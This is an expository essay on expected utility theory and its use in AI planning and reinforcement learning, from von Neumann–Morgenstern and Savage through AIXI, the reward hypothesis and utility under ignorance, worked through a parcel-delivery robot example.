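The robot's utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 depend on an arbitrary choice of 0 for lost and 1 for early. Suppose we choose 20 for lost and 70 for early instead. A late parcel must have the same utility as M(0.8), so it gets 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. In general, if v is any other function whose average represents the agent's preferences, then

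v(o) = v(W) + u(o) × (v(B) − v(W)).

Once we have chosen numbers for the best and worst outcomes, the agent's preferences determine all the others. The utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, which makes them cardinal. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, a late parcel must have utility 8 for this robot. It would have utility 5 for a robot that considered a late parcel as good as an even chance of an early parcel or a lost one. An observer could tell these robots apart by watching them choose between lotteries.

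We can't use these utilities to compare how good outcomes are for different agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank the holidays in the same order and assign Bangkok a utility of 3/4. The three destinations might range from terrible to wonderful for one person, and only from bad to quite bad for the other, yet their preferences between lotteries would be identical. We therefore can't say that sending the first person to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok would do as much good as the reverse.

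An agent that maximises expected utility need not be indifferent to risk, because its utilities already reflect its attitude to risk. Suppose a pauper considers Bernoulli's lottery ticket, which has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, exactly as good as 6,000 ducats for certain. If 0 ducats has utility 0 and 20,000 has utility 1, then 6,000 has utility 0.5. The pauper therefore maximises expected utility by selling the ticket for 7,000 ducats, even though it pays 10,000 on average. Subtracting something further for risk would count his caution twice.

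The parcel robots differ in the same way. The robot that gives late delivery a utility of 0.8 accepts less risk for the sake of speed than the robot that gives it 0.5, but both maximise expected utility. The axioms therefore imply that agents rank plans by expected utility, without a separate assumption that agents should be neutral about risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined" utility as the quantity for which taking averages is legitimate.

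This is a problem for anyone who wants utility to measure how strongly an agent wants something. One robot's owner might think a late parcel almost as good as an early one and not mind risk, while another might think it only half as good but dislike gambling with parcels. Both could answer 0.8, and we can't tell from that answer alone how much reflects desire and how much reflects caution. Utilities also can't capture every kind of caution. An agent that gives a result extra value because it is guaranteed can violate independence, and then no utility function represents its choices as maximizing expected utility.

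A related worry is that the theorem shows only how we can represent an agent. Suppose we replace the utility of each of the robot's outcomes with its square, so that late gets 0.64, and have the robot average the square roots of these numbers. It ranks every plan as before, yet it isn't maximising the average of the new numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, philosophers including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda have asked why the expected utility representation should be the true one. A defender can reply that to have certain utilities is just to have the corresponding preferences, but then has to explain why this description is better than its rivals. The dispute makes little difference to choosing between plans, because all the descriptions give the same ranking. It matters more if we want to use utilities to explain why the agent chose as it did.

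### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, with their agent choosing between lotteries whose chances are already specified. This leaves open how the robot arrives at a 0.6 chance that the fast plan will succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. Even with good weather statistics for the region, she must judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day, so the probabilities that matter for her choice are her own degrees of belief.

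In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences along with the utilities. Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926, without a full proof. Savage's agent chooses between acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, where a state covers whatever the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. A set of states is an event. For the parcel robot, the two plans are acts that depend on the stairs:

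| Plan | Stairs dry | Stairs slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Early | Lost |
| Safe | Late | Late |

The table contains no probabilities, so Savage infers them from the bets the agent prefers. If the robot prefers "early if the stairs are dry, otherwise lost" to "early if the stairs are slippery, otherwise lost", it considers dry stairs more likely than slippery ones.

To get an exact number, the owner can toss a coin ten times, which gives 1,024 sequences of heads and tails. If the robot doesn't mind which sequence it stakes an early delivery on, it gives each one a probability of 1/1,024. If it would rather bet on dry stairs than on any 614 sequences, but would rather bet on any 615 sequences than on dry stairs, its probability for dry stairs is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the range. The owner doesn't have to know whether the coin is fair, because only the robot's indifference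 between the sequences matters.

Savage needed six axioms to make sure that such bets always give consistent answers:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1, ordering | The agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts give the same results outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared results are |
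| P3, state neutrality | The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state, ignoring events it is certain will not happen |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between all acts |
| P6 | If the agent prefers one act to another, then for any outcome we can divide the states into finitely many events so that putting the outcome into either act, on any one of these events, does not reverse the preference |

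The sure-thing principle has the same role as independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Suppose both plans have the robot return the parcel to the mail room if the office is closed. If the robot prefers the safe plan, it should still prefer it when both plans are changed so that the robot leaves the parcel with the porter in that case. P6 resembles continuity and implies that there are events of arbitrarily small probability. A coin that can be tossed any number of times would provide such events.

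If an agent satisfies all six axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique up to zero and unit, such that the agent prefers the act f with the higher value of

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, and f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. Savage first derives the probabilities from the bets and then relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to get the utilities. So the robot's preferences alone can now supply both the 0.6 for dry stairs and the 0.8 for a late parcel.

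To infer an agent's beliefs from preferences, Savage has to assume that the agent's tastes do not depend on the state. If they did, a bet would not reveal belief. Someone who would rather win a glass of lemonade if it is hot than if it is cold might just want lemonade more in hot weather, without thinking hot weather is more likely. The usual remedy is to include the weather in the outcome, so that "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" are different prizes.

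This conflicts with another part of the theory. Savage requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that produces the outcome "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. He also needs constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Luce and Suppes, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, give the example of an act that brings total bliss to everyone, even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. It is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about such acts, and describing outcomes more carefully adds more of these acts. Later theorists have weakened Savage's requirements, but James Joyce argues that even the weakened versions demand too many acts.

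The states must also be independent of the acts. Suppose someone who enjoys smoking treats a long life and a short life as two states. She would rather smoke whether her life is long or short, so by the sure-thing principle and state neutrality, she should smoke. But this ignores that smoking shortens lives. To apply Savage's theory, we have to redescribe the states so that they are independent of her choice, for instance as different ways her body might react to smoke.

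Such a description may always exist, but to find it we have to know which states she considers independent of her acts. That is a fact about her beliefs, which Savage wanted to derive from her preferences. The theorem still holds, but someone setting up a decision problem needs some information about the agent's beliefs before the axioms are reasonable.

### When the choice is evidence

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, does not require independent states. For Jeffrey, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false, and P(o given plan) is the ordinary conditional probability of o if the agent adopts the plan. The smoker can treat the length of her life as uncertain and give a long life a lower probability if she smokes. The theory also does not require impossible acts, because the agent ranks only propositions it considers possible.

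However, a choice can also be evidence about something that it does not affect. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box, or take the closed box together with an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose that she is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice the agent makes, and for simplicity let utility equal dollars. With conditional probabilities, the calculation is:

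EU(closed box only) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Savage instead calculates the probability of an outcome by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the act leads to it, without conditioning on the act. Let x be the probability that the closed box contains $1 million. Taking only that box is worth 1,000,000x. Taking both is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, which is more for any value of x, because the choice cannot change what is already in the box.

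Evidential decision theorists use conditional probabilities, and causal decision theorists use variants of Savage's method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two agree if the acts are probabilistically independent of the states and both use the same probability for each outcome given the act and the state.

Jeffrey's approach has other problems. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that an agent who is still deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to its own choices, and without those probabilities Jeffrey's conditional probabilities are undefined. In his theory, unlike Savage's, an agent's preferences also need not determine a unique probability function. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a proof that two probability functions on the kind of infinite domain Jeffrey uses must be identical if they agree about which propositions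 are likelier. The agent's preferences may therefore not even determine which of two propositions it considers likelier. Jeffrey's impartiality axiom also has little appeal in itself, and he admitted that it "is there because we need it" to reach the result.

### Expected utility in planning programs

None of these theorems gives a method for finding a good plan. *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (Feldman and Sproull 1977) was an early attempt to build expected utility into a planner. Its example is the standard puzzle of a hungry monkey that has to push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. The planner represents actions much as STRIPS does, but it also assigns a cost to each action and a value to the goal.

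In their example, eating is worth 200. For one of the boxes, which they call box B, walking to it costs 13, pushing it 36, climbing it 20 and eating 5, so a successful plan is worth 126. But the box may be made of cardboard, in which case it collapses when the monkey climbs on it. The monkey has then spent 69 and gets nothing. If the box is wooden with probability 0.8, the plan's expected utility is

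0.8 × 126 + 0.2 × (−69) = 87.

With these numbers, Feldman and Sproull can calculate that the monkey should switch from box B to box C if C's probability of being wooden is more than 0.11 higher than B's. A goal-based planner could not weigh a box's distance against its reliability in this way.

They then use expected utility to decide how to improve the plan. Suppose that if box B collapses, the monkey clears it away and tries box C. This continuation is worth 45, compared with 0 for giving up, and it raises the value of the whole plan from 87 to 96. The monkey could also test a box before using it:

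| Plan for box B | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| No test | 87 |
| Thump the box on arrival (costs 10, always right) | 88 |
| Look at the box from a distance (costs 20, right 90 per cent of the time) | 69 |

In each row, the monkey gives up if something goes wrong. Thumping the box saves the monkey from pushing a cardboard box across the room. The test subtracts 10 from the plan's utility. Without that deduction, the plan would be worth about 98, so the information is worth about 11, slightly more than the test subtracts. The visual test could save the monkey the walk, but it subtracts more utility than its information adds. Feldman and Sproull reach an expected utility of 105 by combining tests with plans for recovering from failure.

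Feldman and Sproull also suggest an answer to Haddawy and Rendell's complaint that a planner that follows decision theory strictly can never stop planning. The planner can calculate an upper bound on how good the plan could become with unlimited further planning. If that bound exceeds the plan's present expected utility by less than the utility lost by planning further, the planner should stop and act. They call this a crude approximation because it uses the most that planning could gain rather than the likely gain.

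However, the designer assigns their utilities instead of deriving them from the monkey's preferences between lotteries. Adding up costs and benefits also ignores aversion to risk. A plan worth 126 or −69 ranks equal to a certain 87, even for a monkey that could barely survive the loss of 69. Feldman and Sproull acknowledge the problem and suggest applying a curved function to the total, like the pauper's utility function for ducats.

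Poole (2013), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, gives a general definition of conditional plans, which are plans that depend on what the agent observes. Doing nothing is a plan, and so is a single action. If P and Q are plans, then "P, then Q" is a plan, and so is "if the agent observes C, do P, otherwise do Q", where C must be something the agent can observe.

Poole then defines a set of possible worlds. Each world settles every random matter in advance, including whether the robot would slip at each point and whether its sensors would give a wrong reading. In any one world, a plan leads to exactly one sequence of actions and one utility. The expected utility of plan P is the average over the worlds w:

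EU(P) = Σ p(w) × u(w, P)

Here p(w) is the probability of world w, and u(w, P) is the utility of carrying out plan P in w. The formula has the same form as Savage's, with worlds as states and plans as acts, but Poole specifies the probabilities and utilities directly.

We can apply the definition to the parcel robot by giving it a sensor that checks the stairs and is right 90 per cent of the time. The new plan is to take the short route if the sensor indicates that the stairs are dry, and the long route otherwise.

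| World | Probability | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs dry, sensor right | 0.54 | Early | 1 |
| Stairs dry, sensor wrong | 0.06 | Late | 0.8 |
| Stairs slippery, sensor right | 0.36 | Late | 0.8 |
| Stairs slippery, sensor wrong | 0.04 | Lost | 0 |

The expected utility is 0.54 + 0.048 + 0.288 = 0.876. This is higher than 0.8 for the safe plan and 0.86 for the third route, even though the sensor sometimes sends the robot down slippery stairs. Poole emphasises that an agent can carry out the best plan without reasoning about probabilities, because whoever evaluates the plan does the calculation.

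In Poole's example, a robot has to get into a laboratory. The door is locked with probability 0.9, and the key is in one of two rooms. The key is in the first room with probability 0.7 if the door is locked and 0.2 if it is unlocked. The robot goes to the first room, and an unreliable sensor indicates whether the key is there. If the reading is positive, the robot tries to pick up the key and takes the long way to the door, avoiding the stairs. Otherwise it tries the second room.

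Getting into the laboratory is worth 1,000, a fall down the stairs is worth −1,000, and each unit left from the robot's initial 200 units of resources adds 1. If the door is locked, the key is in the first room and everything works, the robot uses 110 units and the utility is 1,090. If it falls on the way to the first room, which happens with probability 0.1, the utility is −810. The plan's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all the possible worlds, each weighted by its probability, so it includes branches that the robot won't take on a given day.

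Poole's robot receives its utility when the plan ends, so any penalties or rewards along the way have to be part of the final state. This works for a trip to a laboratory. But an agent that runs indefinitely has no final state, so Poole would have to choose an arbitrary stopping point, such as three years from now, to rank its plans by this definition.

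## Expected utility for agents that act over time

Poole's robot finishes once it is in the laboratory, but many agents never finish. Suppose the parcel robot makes a delivery every morning for as long as it works. Monday's delivery can affect Tuesday's, because the robot learns about the stairs, and because a customer who loses a parcel may not come back. To apply expected utility here, we need plans and outcomes that cover every morning, and an expected utility that is well defined even if the mornings never end.

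### Policies and histories

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The sequence of actions and observations is the agent's history. A policy is a complete conditional plan that specifies an action for every history the agent could reach. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, call it an action tree and treat a series of decisions as a single choice of tree, made at the start. This is Savage's single decision about how to live, limited to a fixed number of steps.

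Even short problems have many policies. With two possible actions and two possible observations, an agent has 128 policies over three steps, because it has one decision point at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, with two options at each of these seven points. Over ten steps, it has 2^1,023 policies.

Each policy has a lottery over histories. To find the probability of a history that fits the policy, we multiply the probabilities of its observations, each given what came before it. The definition of expected utility then carries over:

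EU(policy) = the sum, over all histories h, of P(h under the policy) × u(h)

Suppose the robot takes the short route on Monday and repeats it on Tuesday only if Monday's parcel was early. If the stairs are dry with probability 0.6 each morning, the results are "early, early" with probability 0.36, "early, lost" with probability 0.24, and "lost, late" with probability 0.4. The owner needs a utility for each pair of results, and it need not be the sum of the utilities of the two deliveries. If the customer would forgive one lost parcel but not two, "lost, lost" could be much more than twice as bad as one loss.

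*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats histories as outcomes because an agent has no other information about how things turned out. This leaves out anything the agent cannot observe. If an office burns down overnight with the parcel inside, the robot's history is the same as if the parcel were safe, at least until someone tells it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also considers histories made up of the designer's observations, so that a designer can care about things the agent never sees.

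Hibbard claims that an agent needs only a complete and transitive ranking of histories if we derive its preferences between lotteries from that ranking. Comparing lotteries by the average of any utility function that fits the ranking does satisfy all four axioms. But whoever picks the function adds preferences between lotteries that the ranking did not contain, as with the choice between 5 and 8 for a late parcel.

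### Working backwards from the future

Nobody could compare 2 to the power 1,023 policies one at a time. Hibbard instead calculates the value of each history from the values of the histories that could follow it:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the highest v(ha) for any action a)

v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of P(o given ha) × v(hao)

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, and hao is ha followed by the observation o. In this formula, u(h) is only the utility the agent gets at the step where h ends, while v(h) also includes the utility it can expect later. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less, just as a company values next year's profit less than this year's. After each history, the best policy takes the action with the highest v(ha).

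Take the robot with the stair sensor again, for which a late delivery is worth 0.8. It can leave at once, or first spend a step using the sensor. We start with the last decision. The sensor indicates dry stairs with probability 0.58, and the stairs are then really dry with probability 0.54/0.58, or about 0.931. The short route is worth 0.931 and the long route 0.8, so the robot should take the short one. If the sensor indicates slippery stairs, the chance that they are dry is only 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14, and the long route is better. The value of using the sensor is therefore

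γ × (0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.8) = γ × 0.876.

Without the discount, this equals the value we found for the sensor plan under Poole's definition, but we did not have to write the plan down first. If γ is 0.95, using the sensor is worth 0.83, more than the 0.8 from taking the long route immediately. If γ is 0.9, using the sensor is worth only 0.79, so the robot should take the long route immediately.

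Discounting also removes the need for an arbitrary stopping point. Hibbard keeps u between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Steps more than 50 away then add less than 0.05 in total. The formula still allows a wide range of preferences over histories, because u(h) can depend on everything in h. For an agent with a fixed last step, we could set u to 0 before that step and judge the whole history at the end.

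### AIXI

The formula needs a probability for each observation, and a designer often cannot supply one. AIXI, an idealised agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, gets these probabilities from computer programs. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. AIXI considers every program that reproduces the observations so far, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2 to the power −n. Suppose only two programs remain, of 10 and 13 bits, and they predict different observations. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives its prediction a probability of 8/9 and the other 1/9.

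AIXI's observations include a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. If we let u(h) be the latest reward and take the probabilities from the programs, Hibbard's formula gives AIXI's policy.

No computer could follow this policy exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program will eventually produce an output or run for ever. Hutter proved that no agent can get more reward than AIXI in one environment without getting less in another. Hibbard points out that AIXI could still do worse on Earth than agents that start out knowing a good deal about the planet, and says he would not want to ride in a car it was driving. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language can be long in another.

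Sunehag and Hutter ask whether a rational agent needs probabilities. They take the rewards as given and consider contracts that pay or charge a set amount of reward depending on which event occurs. Their agent accepts or rejects every contract, and it rejects a contract exactly when it would accept the reverse one. It accepts any sum or positive multiple of contracts it accepts. It also accepts every contract that cannot lose and no contract that is certain to lose. They prove that such an agent behaves as if it had probabilities, accepting contracts with a positive expected reward and rejecting those with a negative one.

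The result assumes that the agent has an opinion on every contract. Someone who only wants a pizza on time needs to know which of two companies is more likely to be punctual, but doesn't need a probability for either. An agent built for one task may also need only such comparisons.

### When a sum of rewards is enough

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually adds two assumptions to expected utility over histories. The reward at each step depends only on that step, and the value of a history is the sum of its rewards, often discounted. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected value of such a sum.

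Bowling and colleagues show that the hypothesis is trivial if a reward may depend on the whole history. An agent whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms has a utility function over histories, so we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. These rewards add up to the utility of the history. But calculating the reward for today's lost parcel might require remembering every earlier delivery.

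For the reward to depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Let t be a single step, made up of one action and one observation, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and A follows. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for every step t there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

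They state it without utilities, as an indifference between two mixtures of these lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of t·A or B and an even chance of t·B or A. For instance, if t is an hour of recharging, the robot must not care whether the hour comes before a good day or a bad one, as long as the two days are equally likely.

The rest is short. Give the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, a utility of 0, and put it in place of B. Then t·B is just t, and the equation becomes

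u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

u(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when they have a utility function of this form. The agent's preferences determine the discount, which can vary from step to step.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives a similar formula from a condition that is easier to interpret. It assumes that preferences are memoryless, so when the agent compares what could happen from its current state, it can ignore how it got there. Putting the same step t in front of every lottery then leaves their order unchanged. Since utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, the utility of step t followed by lottery A must be u(t·A) = m(t)u(A) + r(t), with m(t) positive. Here r(t) is the reward, and m(t)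 multiplies all future return.

The multiplier can be greater than 1. Suppose the robot can sign a contract that doubles the value of every later delivery. Its preferences could still be memoryless, because the contract scales the values of later options without changing which one is better. But a plain sum of per-step rewards cannot represent the contract's effect unless the state records that the robot has signed it.

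Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a stronger axiom, called additivity, to get the plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1. The agent can then improve each part of a history separately. Under a still stronger axiom, only the starting and final states matter, which suits chess and freestyle swimming but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole performance.

### Pressing a button exactly once

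Some simple goals are not memoryless. Suppose an agent has two moves, and at each it can press a button or wait. Neither action changes its state. The agent wants to press exactly once and doesn't mind when. Let a be the reward for pressing and b the reward for waiting. The last column of the table uses a state that records whether the agent has already pressed. The reward there is 1 for the first press, −1 for another press, and 0 for waiting.

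| History | Sum of rewards | Sum with discount γ | Sum when the state records a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, wait | a + b | a + γb | 1 |
| Wait, press | a + b | b + γa | 1 |
| Press, press | 2a | a + γa | 0 |
| Wait, wait | 2b | b + γb | 0 |

The plain sum ranks both one-press histories highest only if a + b is greater than both 2a and 2b. The first condition requires b to be greater than a, and the second requires a to be greater than b, so no two numbers satisfy both. If a equals b, all four histories are equally good, and the agent has no reason to press exactly once.

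Discounting the second move by γ does not help. For "press, wait" to beat "press, press", γb must be greater than γa, but for "wait, press" to beat "wait, wait", γa must be greater than γb. If γ is 0, the second move doesn't count. Giving each action its own multiplier also fails, because any positive multiplier leaves the same contradiction. The agent prefers waiting after it has pressed and pressing after it has waited, so its preference depends on the past.

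Adding one piece of information to the state solves the problem, as the last column shows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of repair for preferences that depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent should act differently in two states but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. This case violates their fifth axiom, and adding information to the state fixes it too.

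A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the goal was always expressible and we had described the state badly. That is a fair reply for the button, which needs one bit of memory. But if we may add anything to the state, we can add the whole history. The hypothesis then becomes trivial again, and an agent that has to learn from experience would never be in the same state twice.

Researchers have therefore developed other ways to specify goals. A reward machine, for example, keeps a small set of internal states and changes the reward function as it moves between them, much like our record of the press. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 such methods. It finds that several can each express a task that the others cannot, and argues that none is both highly expressive and easy to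 optimise with current techniques. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) adds that writing down a reward function commits the agent to all five axioms, including completeness, whether or not they suit the goal.

### Total cost and the utility of total cost

Planning programs often minimise expected total cost. This is the same as maximising expected utility only if each extra unit of cost is equally bad. Suppose one route always costs 3, while another costs 1 with probability 0.75 and 7 with probability 0.25. The second route has the lower expected cost, 2.5. But if the program's owner particularly wants to avoid high costs, they might give a total cost of c the utility −c². The first route then has an expected utility of −9 and the second has −13, so the owner prefers the first.

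With this utility function, the robot has to remember what it has already spent. Suppose it has spent 10 before it reaches the two routes. The first route brings the total to 13, with utility −169. The second brings it to 11 or 17, with an expected utility of −(0.75 × 121 + 0.25 × 289) = −163. Now the second route is better, although the routes have not changed.

In their work on risk-sensitive planning in the 1990s, Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons used exponential utility functions, which avoid this difficulty. With u(c) = −2^c, the first route has utility −8 and the second −33.5, so this owner also avoids the risk. If the robot has already spent 10, both utilities are multiplied by 2^10 and their order stays the same. The robot can therefore choose its route without knowing its past costs.

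Exponential utility also fits Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula. Add 1 to every utility, so that spending nothing is worth 0. For a step that costs c followed by a history that costs d,

1 − 2^(c+d) = (1 − 2^c) + 2^c × (1 − 2^d).

The reward for the step is 1 − 2^c and the multiplier is 2^c. These preferences are memoryless, but they violate Bowling and colleagues' axiom, which allows no multiplier above 1, because 2^c is greater than 1 for any positive cost c.

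Some forms of caution cannot be expressed as a utility function over total reward. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that wants a high average total with little variance. It first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better if the agent ranks policies by their average total minus more than twice the variance. To follow that policy, the agent must remember its first reward.

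Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the missing information to the state. The agent can then follow the right policy, but its rule is still not an expected utility rule. A certain total of 0 or 4 has no variance, while a coin toss between them has a variance of 4. Because the rule penalizes variance, it values the coin toss at less than the average of the values it gives the two certain totals, which an expected utility rule cannot do.

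### Best policies without rewards

An agent can have a best policy even if no reward function represents its preferences. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study agents that learn from comparisons, as when people rank a language model's answers. Existing guarantees for such methods assumed that the comparisons reflect some reward function. Colaço Carr and colleagues start from preferences between lotteries over histories of a fixed length, and call a policy optimal if no other policy does better from any history the agent could reach.

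An optimal policy provably exists if the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency is half of the independence axiom. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a mixture of A and C is at least as good as a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. A strict preference between A and B may become indifference between the mixtures. The proof does not need continuity.

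The proof works backwards, like Hibbard's formula, but compares lotteries instead of numbers. After each history one step from the end, the agent picks the action with the best lottery. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of these continuations. By consistency, replacing any part of the mixture with something at least as good can't make the whole worse, so the agent can keep the continuations already chosen and pick the best action again. Repeating this back to the start gives an optimal policy.

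One of their examples is an agent that finds one risk unacceptable, like the robot that would accept no chance of losing a parcel. Suppose the robot ranks risky plans only by how small that chance is. Among safe plans, it still prefers early to late. But it is indifferent between two plans with the same 0.1 chance of a loss, even if one is otherwise always early and the other always late. These preferences violate both independence and continuity, so no expected reward represents them. But they are consistent, so the robot has an optimal policy, as does an agent that uses a second measure only to break ties in the first.

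Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that any policy stays best over time. In a simplified version of their counterexample, an agent wants to press a button if a green light is certain to have come on, and otherwise wants to minimize the chance of pressing it. At the start, the light has a 0.5 probability of coming on. Every policy's lottery then includes histories without the light, so the best policies never press the button. Once the light is on, the best policies press it, so no policy is best at both times. The agent will therefore want to abandon whichever plan it judged best at the start.

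Colaço Carr and colleagues' theorem covers only finite sets of actions and observations and a fixed number of steps. Within those limits, working backwards to a best policy does not require the full von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### Averages that do not exist

An expected utility can also fail because the sum has no finite value. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the gamble pays 2^n ducats. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible number of tosses adds 1 ducat to the expected payment. The expected payment is therefore infinite, yet few people would give up everything they own to play.

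Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that Bernoulli first proposed maximising expected utility to solve this problem. As with the pauper's lottery ticket, the utility of a prize need not be proportional to the money. If we ignore the player's other wealth and take the utility of a prize to be its logarithm to base 2, a prize of 2^n ducats has utility n. The expected utility is then 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2, which is the utility of 4 ducats.

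But we can restore the problem by raising the prizes. If the prize for n tosses is 2 to the power 2^n, its base-2 logarithm is 2^n and the expected utility is infinite again. The same method works for any utility function with no upper limit, because for each n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n.

Expected utility can fail to rank plans when it is infinite. Adding a ducat to every prize in a coin-toss gamble with infinite expected utility makes the gamble better on every outcome, but its expected utility is still infinite. Any positive chance of playing also has infinite expected utility, so no mixture of the gamble and nothing is exactly as good as a finite prize better than nothing, which violates continuity. If the prizes alternate between huge gains and huge losses, the expected utility can become the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ⋯, which does not converge.

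This problem also arises for agents that, like AIXI, give some probability to every computable environment. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), Peter de Blanc proved, under certain assumptions, that if such an agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This happens because short programs can describe enormous numbers. Making a program a few bits longer lowers its weight somewhat, but can vastly increase the utility at stake in the environment it describes. The agent can't opt out the way a gambler can refuse to play the St Petersburg game, because in some of the environments it considers, doing nothing also has enormous stakes.

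Hibbard avoids the problem by keeping u between 0 and 1 at each step and discounting later steps. He needs the discounting because otherwise a policy that earns 0.5 at every step and one that earns 1 at every step would both have infinite totals. He needs the bound because utilities that double at each step would have an infinite total even with a discount factor of 0.9, since each discounted term would be 1.8 times the one before. If we instead assign a bounded utility to each whole history, the expectation is finite without discounting.

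Both remedies change what the agent prefers. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit 100 steps away is worth about 1/38,000 of the same benefit now. With an upper limit of 1 on the utility of a whole history, an agent that is certain of a utility of 0.999 would refuse any gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 0, however good the other outcome, because the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.99. Someone might accept these preferences, but it would be odd to accept them only because they make the sums converge.

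### Utility under ignorance

Even a bounded utility function can leave an agent without a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action. If it first does so at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

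An agent has no optimal policy if acting later always brings its reward closer to 1 but never acting gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories have nearly equal utilities if they are the same for long enough. (This is separate from the continuity axiom for lotteries.) Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition. Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function over histories, whether or not it involves rewards.

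Extending AIXI in this way raises the question of how to interpret its probabilities, which can add up to less than 1 over the possible next observations. This happens because some of the programs it considers stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, in which case we need a utility for histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance. On this view, the program has failed to predict what comes next, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation.

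Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. To evaluate a policy under it, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For utilities of 0 or more, it is

the integral, over all levels b from 0 upwards, of ν(u ≥ b),

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the agent definitely assigns to getting a utility of at least b. With ordinary probabilities, this equals expected utility.

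Suppose the parcel robot assigns 0.5 to early, 0.2 to late and 0.1 to lost, with 0.2 missing. The utilities are again 1, 0.8 and 0. The probability of reaching a given utility level is 0.7 for levels up to 0.8 and 0.5 for levels from there to 1. The integral is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. This is also the expected utility if all the missing probability goes to a lost parcel. In general, the Choquet integral here gives the lowest expected utility over all ways of filling in the missing probability.

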